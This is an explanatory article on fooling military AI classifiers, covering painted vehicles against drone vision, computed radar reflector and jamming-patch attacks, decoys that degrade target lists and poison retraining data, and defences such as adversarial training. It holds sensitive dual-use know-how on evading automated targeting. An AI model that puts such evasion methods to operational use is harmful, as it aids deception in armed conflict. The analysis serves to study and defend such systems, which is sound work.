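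Russia's striped trucks probably rely on looking unfamiliar to a classifier. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Russia computed the stripes to defeat a Ukrainian classifier, and the designs vary. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* describes zebra stripes across the body panels, wheels and tyres of Ural and KAMAZ trucks. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that a later truck had black and white swirls.

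The paint appeared while Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, partly with the American-made Hornet. According to RFE/RL, a Hornet operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further steering. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told the broadcaster that strikes are "always authorized by a human". If so, the stripes could help mainly by keeping the software from flagging the truck or by making the drone lose it on the final approach.

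Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, said that patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect a detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint may work better than many people realise. De Cubber also said that military categories have to stay narrow, so that software trained on military buses doesn't flag school buses. Narrow categories are safer for civilians, but they also make it easier for unusual paint to prevent a classifier from recognising a military vehicle.

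Ukrainian commentators are more sceptical. Defence Express, a Ukrainian military publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, said the stripes would probably have little effect on a drone operator, who might not even notice them through a thermal camera. According to UNIAN, Ukrainian experts also objected that the "dazzle" paint on First World War ships disrupted optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances, so it makes practically no sense against machine vision. They are right that the old mechanism doesn't apply, but their objection doesn't address Humphreys's explanation, which depends on what the training pictures contained.

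None of these sources gives a measured effect. Vesti.bg cites a count of 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that was before the stripes attracted attention, and the count doesn't separate painted vehicles from plain ones. Russia's use of the paint is weak evidence that it works, because paint is cheap enough to try on a guess. Ukraine could measure the effect by running its software on stored drone video of striped and plain trucks on the same roads. Brave1 declined to discuss specifics but told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, a claim it would probably make whether or not it was true.

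In an earlier case, images from 2023 showed parked Russian aircraft with tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it difficult for "a lot of computer vision models" to identify a plane. Her remark suggests that somebody had tested software on such images, but RFE/RL quotes no error rates from her. RFE/RL adds that the tyres could mislead long-range missiles programmed to recognise aircraft on the ground, but it cites no case in which they did.

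### From a digital image to a painted vehicle

Adversarial patterns are easiest to test in stored images, where they are clean and their colours are exact. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND research institute, tested how well such patterns work outdoors. They attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove through foliage and open desert. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were attacking, which an enemy would rarely have.

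When the team inserted the patterns digitally, the detectors found almost nothing. Outdoors, the result depended heavily on the drone's altitude. At 100 feet (about 30 metres), detectors could mistake the Jeep for two separate objects. Much above that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer distinguish them clearly. The detectors were not ideal for the test because none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a pattern.

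Height matters because each pixel covers more ground as the camera rises. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view and points straight down. From 30 metres, each pixel covers about 1.8 cm of ground, so a detail 5 cm wide takes up nearly three pixels. From 120 metres, each pixel covers about 7 cm, and the same detail blurs into its surroundings. The vehicle is still more than 50 pixels long, which may be enough for software to find it.

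The RAND team concluded that to fool a distant surveillance aircraft, an army might need patterns at least the size of football fields. This probably overstates the problem for a camera with a long lens, which would enlarge the pattern along with the vehicle. The limit is then the number of pixels the vehicle fills. If software can recognise a truck from 40 pixels, the pattern has to work within those 40 pixels. Broad stripes remain visible at low resolution better than fine blotches do, but they give a designer fewer ways to influence the classifier's score.

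Software gets many attempts to identify a vehicle in video. If a pattern worked in 99 per cent of frames, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, according to the study, which is one frame in 100 at 30 frames a second. This calculation treats each frame as an independent trial, although successive frames are nearly identical. In practice, a pattern might work for a minute and then fail for ten seconds when the drone turns. A tracker could still use those ten seconds to locate the vehicle.

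Dust, rain and shadow weaken a pattern further by changing the colours that reach the camera. A designer can include such conditions in $T$, but a pattern that has to work in all of them will usually do less well in each. Heat cameras are a bigger problem. Business Standard, citing The War Zone, notes that many drones carry thermal sensors, on which paint may have little effect.

Designers also rarely know which classifier the enemy uses. RAND's Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with a small network that sorted everyday photographs into ten classes and labelled 73 per cent of them correctly before the attack. They then slightly altered the pixels, assuming the attacker knew different amounts about the network.

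| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal numbers | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither the data nor the design still reduced the accuracy by 55 percentage points. The study nevertheless lists the need for detailed knowledge among the main reasons such attacks are impractical. Its own figures suggest that lacking this knowledge was a fairly small handicap in this test, and that moving the pattern from the computer to the Jeep weakened the attack far more. But a military detector could be harder to imitate than this simple network. An army also gets no feedback from the enemy's software, so it may not learn that its pattern has failed until it loses the vehicle.

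The study judged that patterns for hiding objects were a smaller risk to American forces than academic research implied, partly because cheaper methods of concealment often work better. Later evidence gives only limited reason to revise this judgment. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeated the warning that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice. It added that, for an attacker with access to the enemy's computers, a cyberattack on the AI system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on its inputs. Yu and Chopra worked with real objects, but these were plastic models a few centimetres high.

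The kind of camera that threatens a truck has changed since 2022. The RAND scenario involved distant surveillance aircraft, whereas a small attack drone flies right up to its target. It will pass through the distances at which the Jeep's patterns had an effect, and it may be using its own recognition software at the time. But the drone usually has to find the truck from much farther away, and its operator may already have selected the truck before the drone reaches those distances.

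### Why radar images are different

A synthetic aperture radar image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but the brightness of each spot shows how strongly it reflected the radar's pulses. That depends mainly on shape, angle and material. Ordinary paint barely changes these, so a striped truck and a green one would look nearly the same.

Someone editing a stored radar image can brighten one pixel and darken the next. On the ground, a piece of metal usually adds a bright spot. Making a spot darker takes absorbent material, a radar shadow, or a second echo that cancels the first. Cancellation requires great precision. At 9.6 GHz, the wavelength is 3.1 cm, so moving a reflector 8 mm closer to the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength. An echo that had reinforced its neighbour then cancels it.

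A radar image also changes more abruptly with viewing angle than a photograph does. A flat metal panel can return a bright flash in one direction and almost nothing a few degrees away. The averaging formula still applies, but $A$ has to reproduce the radar's whole imaging process, from the outgoing pulses to the final picture.

Much of this research has taken shortcuts. *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a Chinese survey of attacks on radar target recognition, describes even methods based on radar physics as "pseudo-physical" because they tend to apply the physics only to the finished image. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism. One earlier method could put a bright spot in a vehicle's radar shadow, where a real reflector would return nothing because the pulses never reach it.

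### Three recent attacks on radar classifiers

Research in this area usually uses the corner reflector, three metal plates set at right angles that send radar waves back the way they came. A reflector about 30 cm wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. In a simulation for the RAND study, a reflector on the centre of each vehicle cut a detector's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect.

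Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, wanted to place reflectors on and around a vehicle so that a classifier would mislabel it from any direction, because an army often can't know where the radar will be. Their software varied the position and tilt of the reflectors, simulated the image from many angles, and kept the arrangements that caused the largest average error.

The images came from MSTAR, a dataset that DARPA and the US Air Force collected in the 1990s. It contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Without reflectors, the classifier labelled 99.6 per cent of its test images correctly. The table gives the share of these correctly labelled images that the classifier mislabelled after the team added simulated reflectors.

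| Reflectors | What the attacker knew about the radar's direction | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact angle | 99.2% |
| 1 | Angle to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 3 | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |

The last row is the kind of control that the striped trucks lack. Four reflectors in random positions covered the same directions and looked just as odd, but misled the classifier only about a tenth as often. Most of the effect therefore came from the computed arrangement rather than the presence of unfamiliar bright spots.

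The 99.2 per cent figure deserves less weight, because the team tested each arrangement on the same image it had used to compute that arrangement. The figure still shows how much earlier studies gained by assuming that the attacker knew the angle. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, since satellites follow predictable orbits and the owner of a parked launcher could calculate when and where one would pass. But ICEYE alone was operating 48 radar satellites by June 2025, and a reflector set for one pass could be badly placed for the next.

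*SAIPAS* also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's technical settings and can position each reflector precisely. The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle's hull, and cases where the vehicle hides a reflector from the radar. Reflectors in some of the computed positions might obstruct a turret or a sight. If the vehicle drives away from reflectors on the ground, its crew has to set them up again. Arrangements computed for one classifier often did worse against another, although those computed for the main classifier fooled a different network, AlexNet, in 76.9 per cent of cases.

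A second problem is that a network can score well partly by learning the field around the tank, because all the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai found that networks trained on these images gave more weight to the background than to the vehicle. Their attack exploits this by warping the image slightly, allowing small shifts at the centre and larger ones around the edge. It misled eight networks in 78.6 per cent of cases on average, compared with 74.1 per cent for the best earlier method.

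No army can bend a field in this way, and the team accepts that a physical version would be challenging. The finding about backgrounds is more useful than the attack because it suggests that success against a classifier trained on MSTAR, including in *SAIPAS*, may be weak evidence of success against a military classifier trained on vehicles in many different places.

Another Fudan study uses a jammer instead of reflectors, at least in principle. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, computed a faint patch that darkens parts of a ship in a radar image. They limited the patch's strength according to the ship's brightness to make an analyst less likely to notice the patch. On 100 test images, the detector's score fell from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100. The share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and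 false detections rose from about one per 23 images to one per image.

The best rival method reduced the score only to 64.0, but the comparison was uneven because the team placed its own patch over the ships and the rival patches at random positions. The team also averaged over crops, rotations and changes of brightness, which alter a finished image but don't reproduce the view of a radar passing on the ship's other side. A real version would need a jammer that sent back signals precise enough to weaken selected parts of the ship's echo. The team described this only as a possibility and didn't transmit any signals.

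The RAND study had already questioned the point of such an attack. A force with a jammer that can insert false information anywhere in a radar image could hide the ship from both people and software, so it would gain little from faint changes that mislead only software. The Fudan team responds that faint changes are harder to notice than heavy jamming. This is a fair point if an analyst checks each image, but a weaker one if nobody does. Lemeire and colleagues also argue that subtlety matters less for radar because its images are so hard for people to interpret.

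All three attacks have therefore been run only on computers. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a radar classifier of this type, and that researchers commonly call their methods "physical" even when they only simulate the physics. The first claim, which covers only published research, appears to be current, since the latest version of their paper cites a web page consulted on 6 October 2026 and the two Fudan papers from the same year offer no counterexample.

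### How soon a pattern stops working, and who can see it

Once Ukraine has enough pictures of striped trucks, it can add them to its training data. Humphreys thinks it would need thousands, after which Russia could change the paint. The RAND study estimated that developing a fix takes days to weeks and that distributing new software may take only hours. The time needed to notice the problem is much less predictable, because it depends on luck and on how often somebody checks what the software missed.

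A pattern therefore tends to last longest when few vehicles carry it. Paint on a handful of trucks may go unnoticed for months, but it protects only those trucks. If every truck were painted, the enemy would soon have the thousands of images needed to retrain its classifier. Russia could give each truck a different design, but a classifier trained on enough of them might learn to rely on the truck's shape and ignore its paint. Designers also fit a computed pattern to one version of a classifier, so an ordinary software update could make it ineffective even if the enemy never noticed the pattern.

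Stripes can also help people looking for the truck. In an invented example, software flags 90 per cent of plain trucks and 60 per cent of striped ones. Of the trucks the software misses, an operator watching video from a single drone notices 60 per cent of the plain ones and, because the stripes stand out, 90 per cent of the striped ones. Together, the software and the operator find 96 per cent of each kind, so the stripes make the truck no harder to find.

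Now suppose one operator supervises several drones, which RFE/RL says the Hornet's design could allow. The operator has less time for each video and notices only 10 per cent of the plain trucks the software missed and 30 per cent of the striped ones. Total detection falls to 91 per cent for plain trucks and 72 per cent for striped ones. The paint is now worth using because the software does most of the searching.

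Reflectors have a similar drawback, because a cluster of very bright spots in a radar image usually means something man-made. Simple software can find such a cluster without a trained classifier, and the enemy may send a drone with a camera to look more closely.

The risk is greater for the trucks because they share the roads with civilian traffic. A green KAMAZ may resemble a civilian lorry from the air, so both the operator and the software have to tell them apart. Few civilian lorries are likely to have zebra stripes, so once the software is retrained, the stripes could become one of the most reliable signs that a truck is military.

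## How false signatures make a target list unreliable

A dummy or a coat of paint misleads a classifier about one object at a time, but a commander usually receives a list of objects and has to decide how much of it to believe. The classifier's accuracy in testing is not enough to judge this, because the list's reliability also depends on how many decoys the enemy has put out and how good they are.

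### Accuracy and precision

Suppose an enemy fields 100 missile launchers and 300 decoys, and software examines all 400. If it flags 90 per cent of the launchers (the detection rate) and 20 per cent of the decoys (the false alarm rate), it flags 90 launchers and 60 decoys. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets, is then 90 out of 150, or 60 per cent.

Accuracy is the share of all objects that the software labels correctly. The software correctly flagged 90 launchers and rejected 240 decoys, so its accuracy is 82.5 per cent. Software that flagged nothing would still score 75 per cent, because three-quarters of the objects are decoys.

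Measured precision also depends on the mix of launchers and decoys in the test. If the developers had used 100 of each, the software would have flagged 90 launchers and 20 decoys, a precision of 82 per cent. They could report that figure honestly, but a commander facing three decoys for every launcher would still get a precision of 60 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. In the notation of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a study of systems that flag people, $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of all the objects that are real targets), $s$ is the detection rate and $q$ is the false alarm rate. Then

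$$\Pr(\text{real} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + q\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.25$, $s = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, this gives 0.6 again. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the software runs, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 3. A flag multiplies them by $s/q = 4.5$, giving odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

The multiplier depends on the software and the type of decoy, but the starting odds depend on the ratio of real launchers to decoys on the battlefield. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) illustrates the effect of starting odds with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS's multiplier for violent crime is about 4.3, close to the one in the launcher example. Where 17.3 per cent of defendants reoffend, 47 per cent of its flags are correct. The projected share falls to 18 per cent if 5 per cent reoffend, and to 8 per cent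 if 2 per cent do. Likewise, an enemy who trebled the number of decoys to 900 would cut the precision of the launcher list to 33 per cent without making any decoy more convincing.

Many people find it hard to believe that a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false positives when the thing it looks for is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women tested have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those with a positive result have it. Even doctors often say 80 per cent instead.

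Now suppose the enemy improves the decoys, so that half of them pass as launchers. The software flags 90 launchers and 150 decoys, and precision falls to 37.5 per cent. The commander's staff may think the list has become more reliable if they still trust the old test results, which put the false alarm rate at 20 per cent. At that rate, 240 flags among 400 objects would mean that the enemy has about 229 launchers, so the staff would expect 206 of the 240 candidates, or 86 per cent, to be real.

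### Where to set the threshold

The software flags an object when its score exceeds a threshold. If a stricter threshold passes 50 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of the original decoys, the list shrinks to 65 candidates, of which 50 are real. Precision rises to 77 per cent, but the software now misses half the launchers. Its accuracy still improves slightly, to about 84 per cent, which is another reason to distrust accuracy as a guide.

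The better threshold depends partly on how many missiles the commander has. Assume that each missile destroys whatever it hits. With 50 missiles, the commander would destroy about 38 launchers using the strict list and 30 using the looser one. With 150 missiles, the commander would destroy only 50 using the strict list, because it runs out of candidates, and 90 using the looser one. With more than about 83 missiles, the commander would destroy more launchers using the looser list.

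The looser list adds 85 candidates, 40 of which are launchers. Firing one missile at each of the 85 is worthwhile if destroying a launcher is worth more than about 2.1 missiles. That conclusion could change completely if the false targets might be civilian vehicles.

A commander could also keep the looser list and attack the highest-scoring targets first. This gets the benefits of both thresholds as long as real launchers tend to score higher than decoys, but good decoys are designed to prevent that.

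### When two sensors make the same mistake

Sensor fusion helps if the sensors make their errors independently. Suppose the force adds a second, identical sensor against the improved decoys and keeps only the objects that both sensors flag. A launcher passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and a decoy with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so 81 launchers and 75 decoys remain. Precision rises from 37.5 to 52 per cent, but the force misses nine more launchers.

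Identical sensors rarely err independently. If a decoy's heater fools one thermal camera, it will probably fool another of the same model. The correlation $\rho$ measures how far the sensors' results coincide, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always agree. If each sensor flags a certain kind of object with probability $q$, both flag it with probability

$$q^2 + \rho\,q\,(1-q).$$

The table applies this to the improved decoys, with the same correlation for launchers and decoys.

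| Correlation between the sensors | Launchers left | Decoys left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 75 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 113 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 88 | 135 | 40% |
| 1 | 90 | 150 | 37.5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, most of the benefit has gone, although the commander still sees that two sensors agree on every candidate.

Different sensors can still produce the same error if their classifiers learned from the same data. A 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article gave the example of a model that learns to recognise destroyers by their grey hulls, and so might classify a repainted destroyer as a container ship. Two networks trained on the same photographs could both learn this shortcut, and would then both misidentify the repainted ship.

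Radar classifiers also rely on backgrounds in datasets other than MSTAR. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested a network on ATRNet-STAR, which contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. After the researchers removed the vehicle from each image, the network still named its type correctly 63.3 per cent of the time, evidently from the background. Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time if all types were equally common. When the scene changed between training and testing, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. A second network trained on the same images would be a poor check on the first, because it could easily rely on the same backgrounds.

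Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge in 2025, recommended using different sensor types with separately trained classifiers so that an attack on one channel would not disable the whole system, but she offered no measurements. Even separately trained classifiers will tend to be fooled by the same decoys, because decoys vary in quality. Suppose half the decoys have the right shape, heat and radar echo, and the other half are bare inflatables that fool nothing. A camera, a thermal sensor and a radar will each mistake the same half for real targets. So 50 per cent of the decoys will pass all three, whereas someone who measured each sensor separately and multiplied the results would expect 12.5 per cent.

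In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the fragility of military AI, Jatho and Kroll (2022) call it an open question whether combining sensor data makes a system harder to deceive. They argue that extra sensors complicate the deceiver's job but also create more ways to manipulate the model. The second point applies best to a single model that takes in all the data together. If separate classifiers have to agree before an object is listed as a target, a decoy must fool all of them, but someone hiding a real launcher needs to fool only one. Requiring agreement therefore removes decoys from the list but also makes camouflage more effective.

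### Why a high score may mean little

Even a well-calibrated classifier's score depends on the mix of objects in its training data, so a score of 0.9 does not always mean a 90 per cent chance that the object is real. If half the training examples were launchers and half were decoys, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 that an object from that mix is a launcher. With three decoys for every launcher in the field, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If only one object in 100 is a launcher, they fall to 1 to 11, or about 8 per cent.

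These corrections assume that the objects in the field resemble those in training. When an object is out of distribution, the score may have almost no connection with the chance of being right. The reason lies partly in how the software calculates it. A network usually derives its scores $p_i$ from a raw number $z_i$ for each class:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Only the differences between the raw numbers affect the result. Suppose a real launcher produces raw numbers of 10 for launcher, 7 for truck and 6 for bus, which give a launcher score of 0.94. A strange object that matches all three classes poorly might produce 5, 2 and 1, and its launcher score is also 0.94. The conversion discards the evidence that the object matched every class poorly.

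In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a similar failure in an experimental US Air Force target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson gave round figures and no sample size, so the size of this gap is uncertain. He attributed the failure to the wrong training data. That explanation fits the later radar study, where accuracy depended on how far the viewing angle was from the nearest training angle.

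Nobody was trying to deceive the program, but the designers of a new kind of decoy create the same difficulty deliberately, because they know what their opponent has already seen. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test objects therefore resemble the training objects, and a decoy that the enemy has kept hidden appears in neither part.

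### Published figures for Project Maven

The best-documented military classifiers belong to Project Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Pentagon's current targeting system. Most of the published figures on it are second-hand. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026) both review *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. York (2024), in *NYT*, repeats figures from Bloomberg, and Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats one from Defense One.

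| Place and time | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, a week into combat trials that began in December 2017 | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines, undated | 70% success, falling to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, reported in April 2024 | Tanks identified about 60% of the time, 30% in snow (soldiers 84%) | York |
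| Ukraine, "long after" Maven's arrival | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These figures measure different things. The Somalia figure is in effect a precision below 50 per cent. It may be consistent with the 80 per cent accuracy from the Middle East, since the launcher example also combines high accuracy with much lower precision, but the places and users differed too. The 60 per cent for tanks looks like a detection rate, and York gives no false alarm rate for it. *Point, click, destroy* does not define "success", though it attributes the drop in the Philippines to people walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

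The figure of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre is the most useful for a commander, but precision, the share of detections that are correct, also depends on the number of real targets. Suppose, for illustration, that Maven also found 60 per cent of the vehicles in the same area. With 50 enemy vehicles per square kilometre, as in a stalled armoured column, 30 out of 40 detections would be correct, a precision of 75 per cent. With one vehicle per square kilometre, precision would be about 6 per cent. A force that disperses its vehicles therefore makes the enemy's target list less reliable, even if it builds no decoys.

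Maven's early trouble in Ukraine came partly from unfamiliar objects. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks in February 2022, and that engineers retrained them overnight on new images. Tanks with their turrets blown off were another problem. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven in 2023, had not usually trained its models on destroyed equipment and was starting to do so. A wreck that the software mistakes for a working tank acts as an unintended decoy.

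None of the figures separates errors caused by enemy decoys from ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how Maven would perform against an opponent trying hard to deceive it. They are also old, and Maven has probably improved since 2024, though Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on board the Pentagon's autonomous drones had not been successful.

Even a correct detection can lead to the wrong target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor who lost an arm said he and the two friends who died were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software had found a real vehicle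 and people had wrongly treated it as a threat, yet a count of correct detections would still include it as a success.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths mentioned in the article's title does not establish that Maven made targeting less accurate, since other things also changed. Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified, and without it outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect from that of, say, a larger bombing campaign.

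### How one false report becomes several

Modern command systems collect reports in one place, which helps a commander compare evidence but also lets one false report reappear in several forms. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the Maven Smart System as a "single pane of glass" for data from many sources, and Manson puts the number of feeds at around 179.

Suppose a radio receiver picks up signals that imitate a command post. The system sends a drone to the position, and the pilot, who already expects a command post, reports one. A staff officer mentions it in a written summary, and another unit, which has observed nothing itself, enters the summary as a new report. The map now shows three sources for the command post, although all three stem from the same deception.

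In the original launcher example, the odds start at 1 to 3, and one flag multiplies them by 4.5, giving 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If the system counts a copy of the same report as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and gets 87 per cent. A second copy raises that to 97 per cent. The true probability is still 60 per cent, because the copies add no new information. Software can avoid this error by recording where each report came from, but that record may be lost when an officer rewrites a summary.

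Mistakes about which object a report refers to can be just as harmful. Jatho and Kroll recall how the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's old track identifier to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked about the contact under the old identifier, an operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter. The crew thought this described the airliner, which was heading towards the ship, and fired. An opponent who creates many false tracks would increase the risk of such mix-ups, because the system would have more tracks to keep apart.

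### Decoys in the training data

False targets can also damage the next version of the classifier. Developers need about 10,000 labelled images for a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and a war supplies new ones every day. If a damage check records a burnt dummy as a destroyed launcher, its picture may enter the training data with that label.

Suppose analysts accept all 240 candidates from the example with improved decoys and add their images to 1,000 correctly labelled pictures of launchers. Of the new labels, 150 are wrong, or 12 per cent of the enlarged set. The retrained software will tend to treat the decoys' particular traits as signs of a launcher. If it then flags 70 per cent of decoys instead of 50, and still flags 90 per cent of launchers, precision falls from 37.5 to 30 per cent. The software also does not learn to recognise the ten launchers it missed, because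 they never reach the analysts.

Splitting the data at random into training and test sets would put some of the decoys mislabelled as launchers in the test set. Calling them launchers would then count as correct, so the software's measured accuracy could rise even as its performance in the field got worse.

The published accounts of Maven do not report this kind of contamination, though overnight retraining on battlefield images leaves little time to check labels. One crude check is to compare the number of launchers recorded as destroyed with a reasonable estimate of the enemy's stock. A force that fired at all 240 candidates and believed every damage report would record 240 destroyed launchers when the enemy had only 100. The force could tell from this comparison that most of the records were false, but not which ones to remove from the training data.

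## Making classifiers harder to deceive, and testing whether it worked

Cleaning up the training data repairs a classifier after the enemy has fooled it. Developers can also make a classifier harder to fool in the first place. Several methods help in laboratory tests, but many of those tests used attackers who did not try to get around the defence.

### Training on deceptive examples

The best-established defence is adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and the training procedure then adjusts the classifier to label the changed image correctly:

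$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $\tilde{x}$ is the changed image. $L$ measures the error of the classifier $f_\theta$, which has parameters $\theta$. The inner part represents the attacker's best change within the limit $\varepsilon$, and the outer part represents the developer's best response to it.

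Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three radar classifiers in this way and then attacked them by changing each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The table shows the share of images that each network labelled correctly. The vehicle images come from MSTAR, the 1990s radar dataset, and the ship images from a separate collection.

| Network | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, attacked | Ships, no attack | Ships, attacked |
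|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

The best network still lost 11 percentage points under attack. The ship results were poor even without an attack. The team attributes this to the dataset, in which some classes are much rarer than others. Only 500 ship images were available for training, and a force may have just as few images of a rare enemy launcher.

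Adversarial training often requires a larger network, which is a problem for a drone or small satellite. But one team shrank AlexNet to about an eighteenth of its size, and its accuracy under attack fell by only about two percentage points. On a programmable chip, it labelled an image in about a fifth of a millisecond, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle.

A bigger limitation is that the test used a longer version of the attack from training. A metal reflector adds a few very bright spots instead of changing every pixel slightly, so these figures are weak evidence of protection against reflectors. Developers could add simulated reflectors to the training, but the enemy could then try something else. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) recommends including patches in physically realistic positions in both training and tests,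 because patches on a vehicle affect a detector differently from patches beside it. That study covered one detector and a few vehicles.

A classifier can also seem robust for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University use the term "negative robustness" for radar classifiers that resist an attack because they rely on the background. If a classifier recognises a tank by the field around it, changing the tank's image has little effect. The team found this with software that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the label. Such explanations help developers find the problem, but, as Shaza Arif noted in The Forge, they do not make the classifier more robust.

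### Checking one measurement against another

Physical checks can catch a decoy that is missing from the classifier's training data. Suppose a radar detects a bomber-sized echo 10 km away, and a camera pointing in the same direction finds an object that spans 0.3 milliradians. Multiplying the distance by the angle gives a width of 3 metres, which is far too small for a bomber, so the software can reject the label "bomber".

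A full-size decoy would pass this check, and cloud could prevent the camera from making it. When two sensors disagree, the software may be unable to tell which one the enemy has deceived, though more sensors help. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests software that compares reports from cooperating sensors and estimates how far to trust them. In several tests, the software's detection rate was about 87 per cent when an attack altered one object and 94 per cent when it altered three. Against another type of attack, the rates were only about 51 and 77 per cent.

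A deceiver who adds one false target is therefore more likely to escape notice than one who adds several. The method would also probably fail if the enemy deceived most sensors in the same way, because the one correct report would then look false.

### Letting a classifier answer "unknown"

A classifier has to give a strange object one of its known labels unless its developers allow it to abstain. The simplest way to let it abstain is to reject any object whose highest score is below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that this method assumes unknown objects receive low scores. Answers from the US Air Force program that was 90 per cent confident but right 25 per cent of the time would have passed most such thresholds.

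Other methods use information from an earlier stage of the calculation. Before a network produces its scores, it converts the image into a list of numbers $h(x)$, which developers can treat as a point in space. They can calculate the average point $\mu_k$ for each known class $k$ and reject an object that is far from all of them:

$$\min_k \|h(x)-\mu_k\| > \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets the maximum allowed distance. According to the survey, a related method rejected unknown images and even many adversarial ones, but there are too many possible unknown objects for any method to prepare for all of them.

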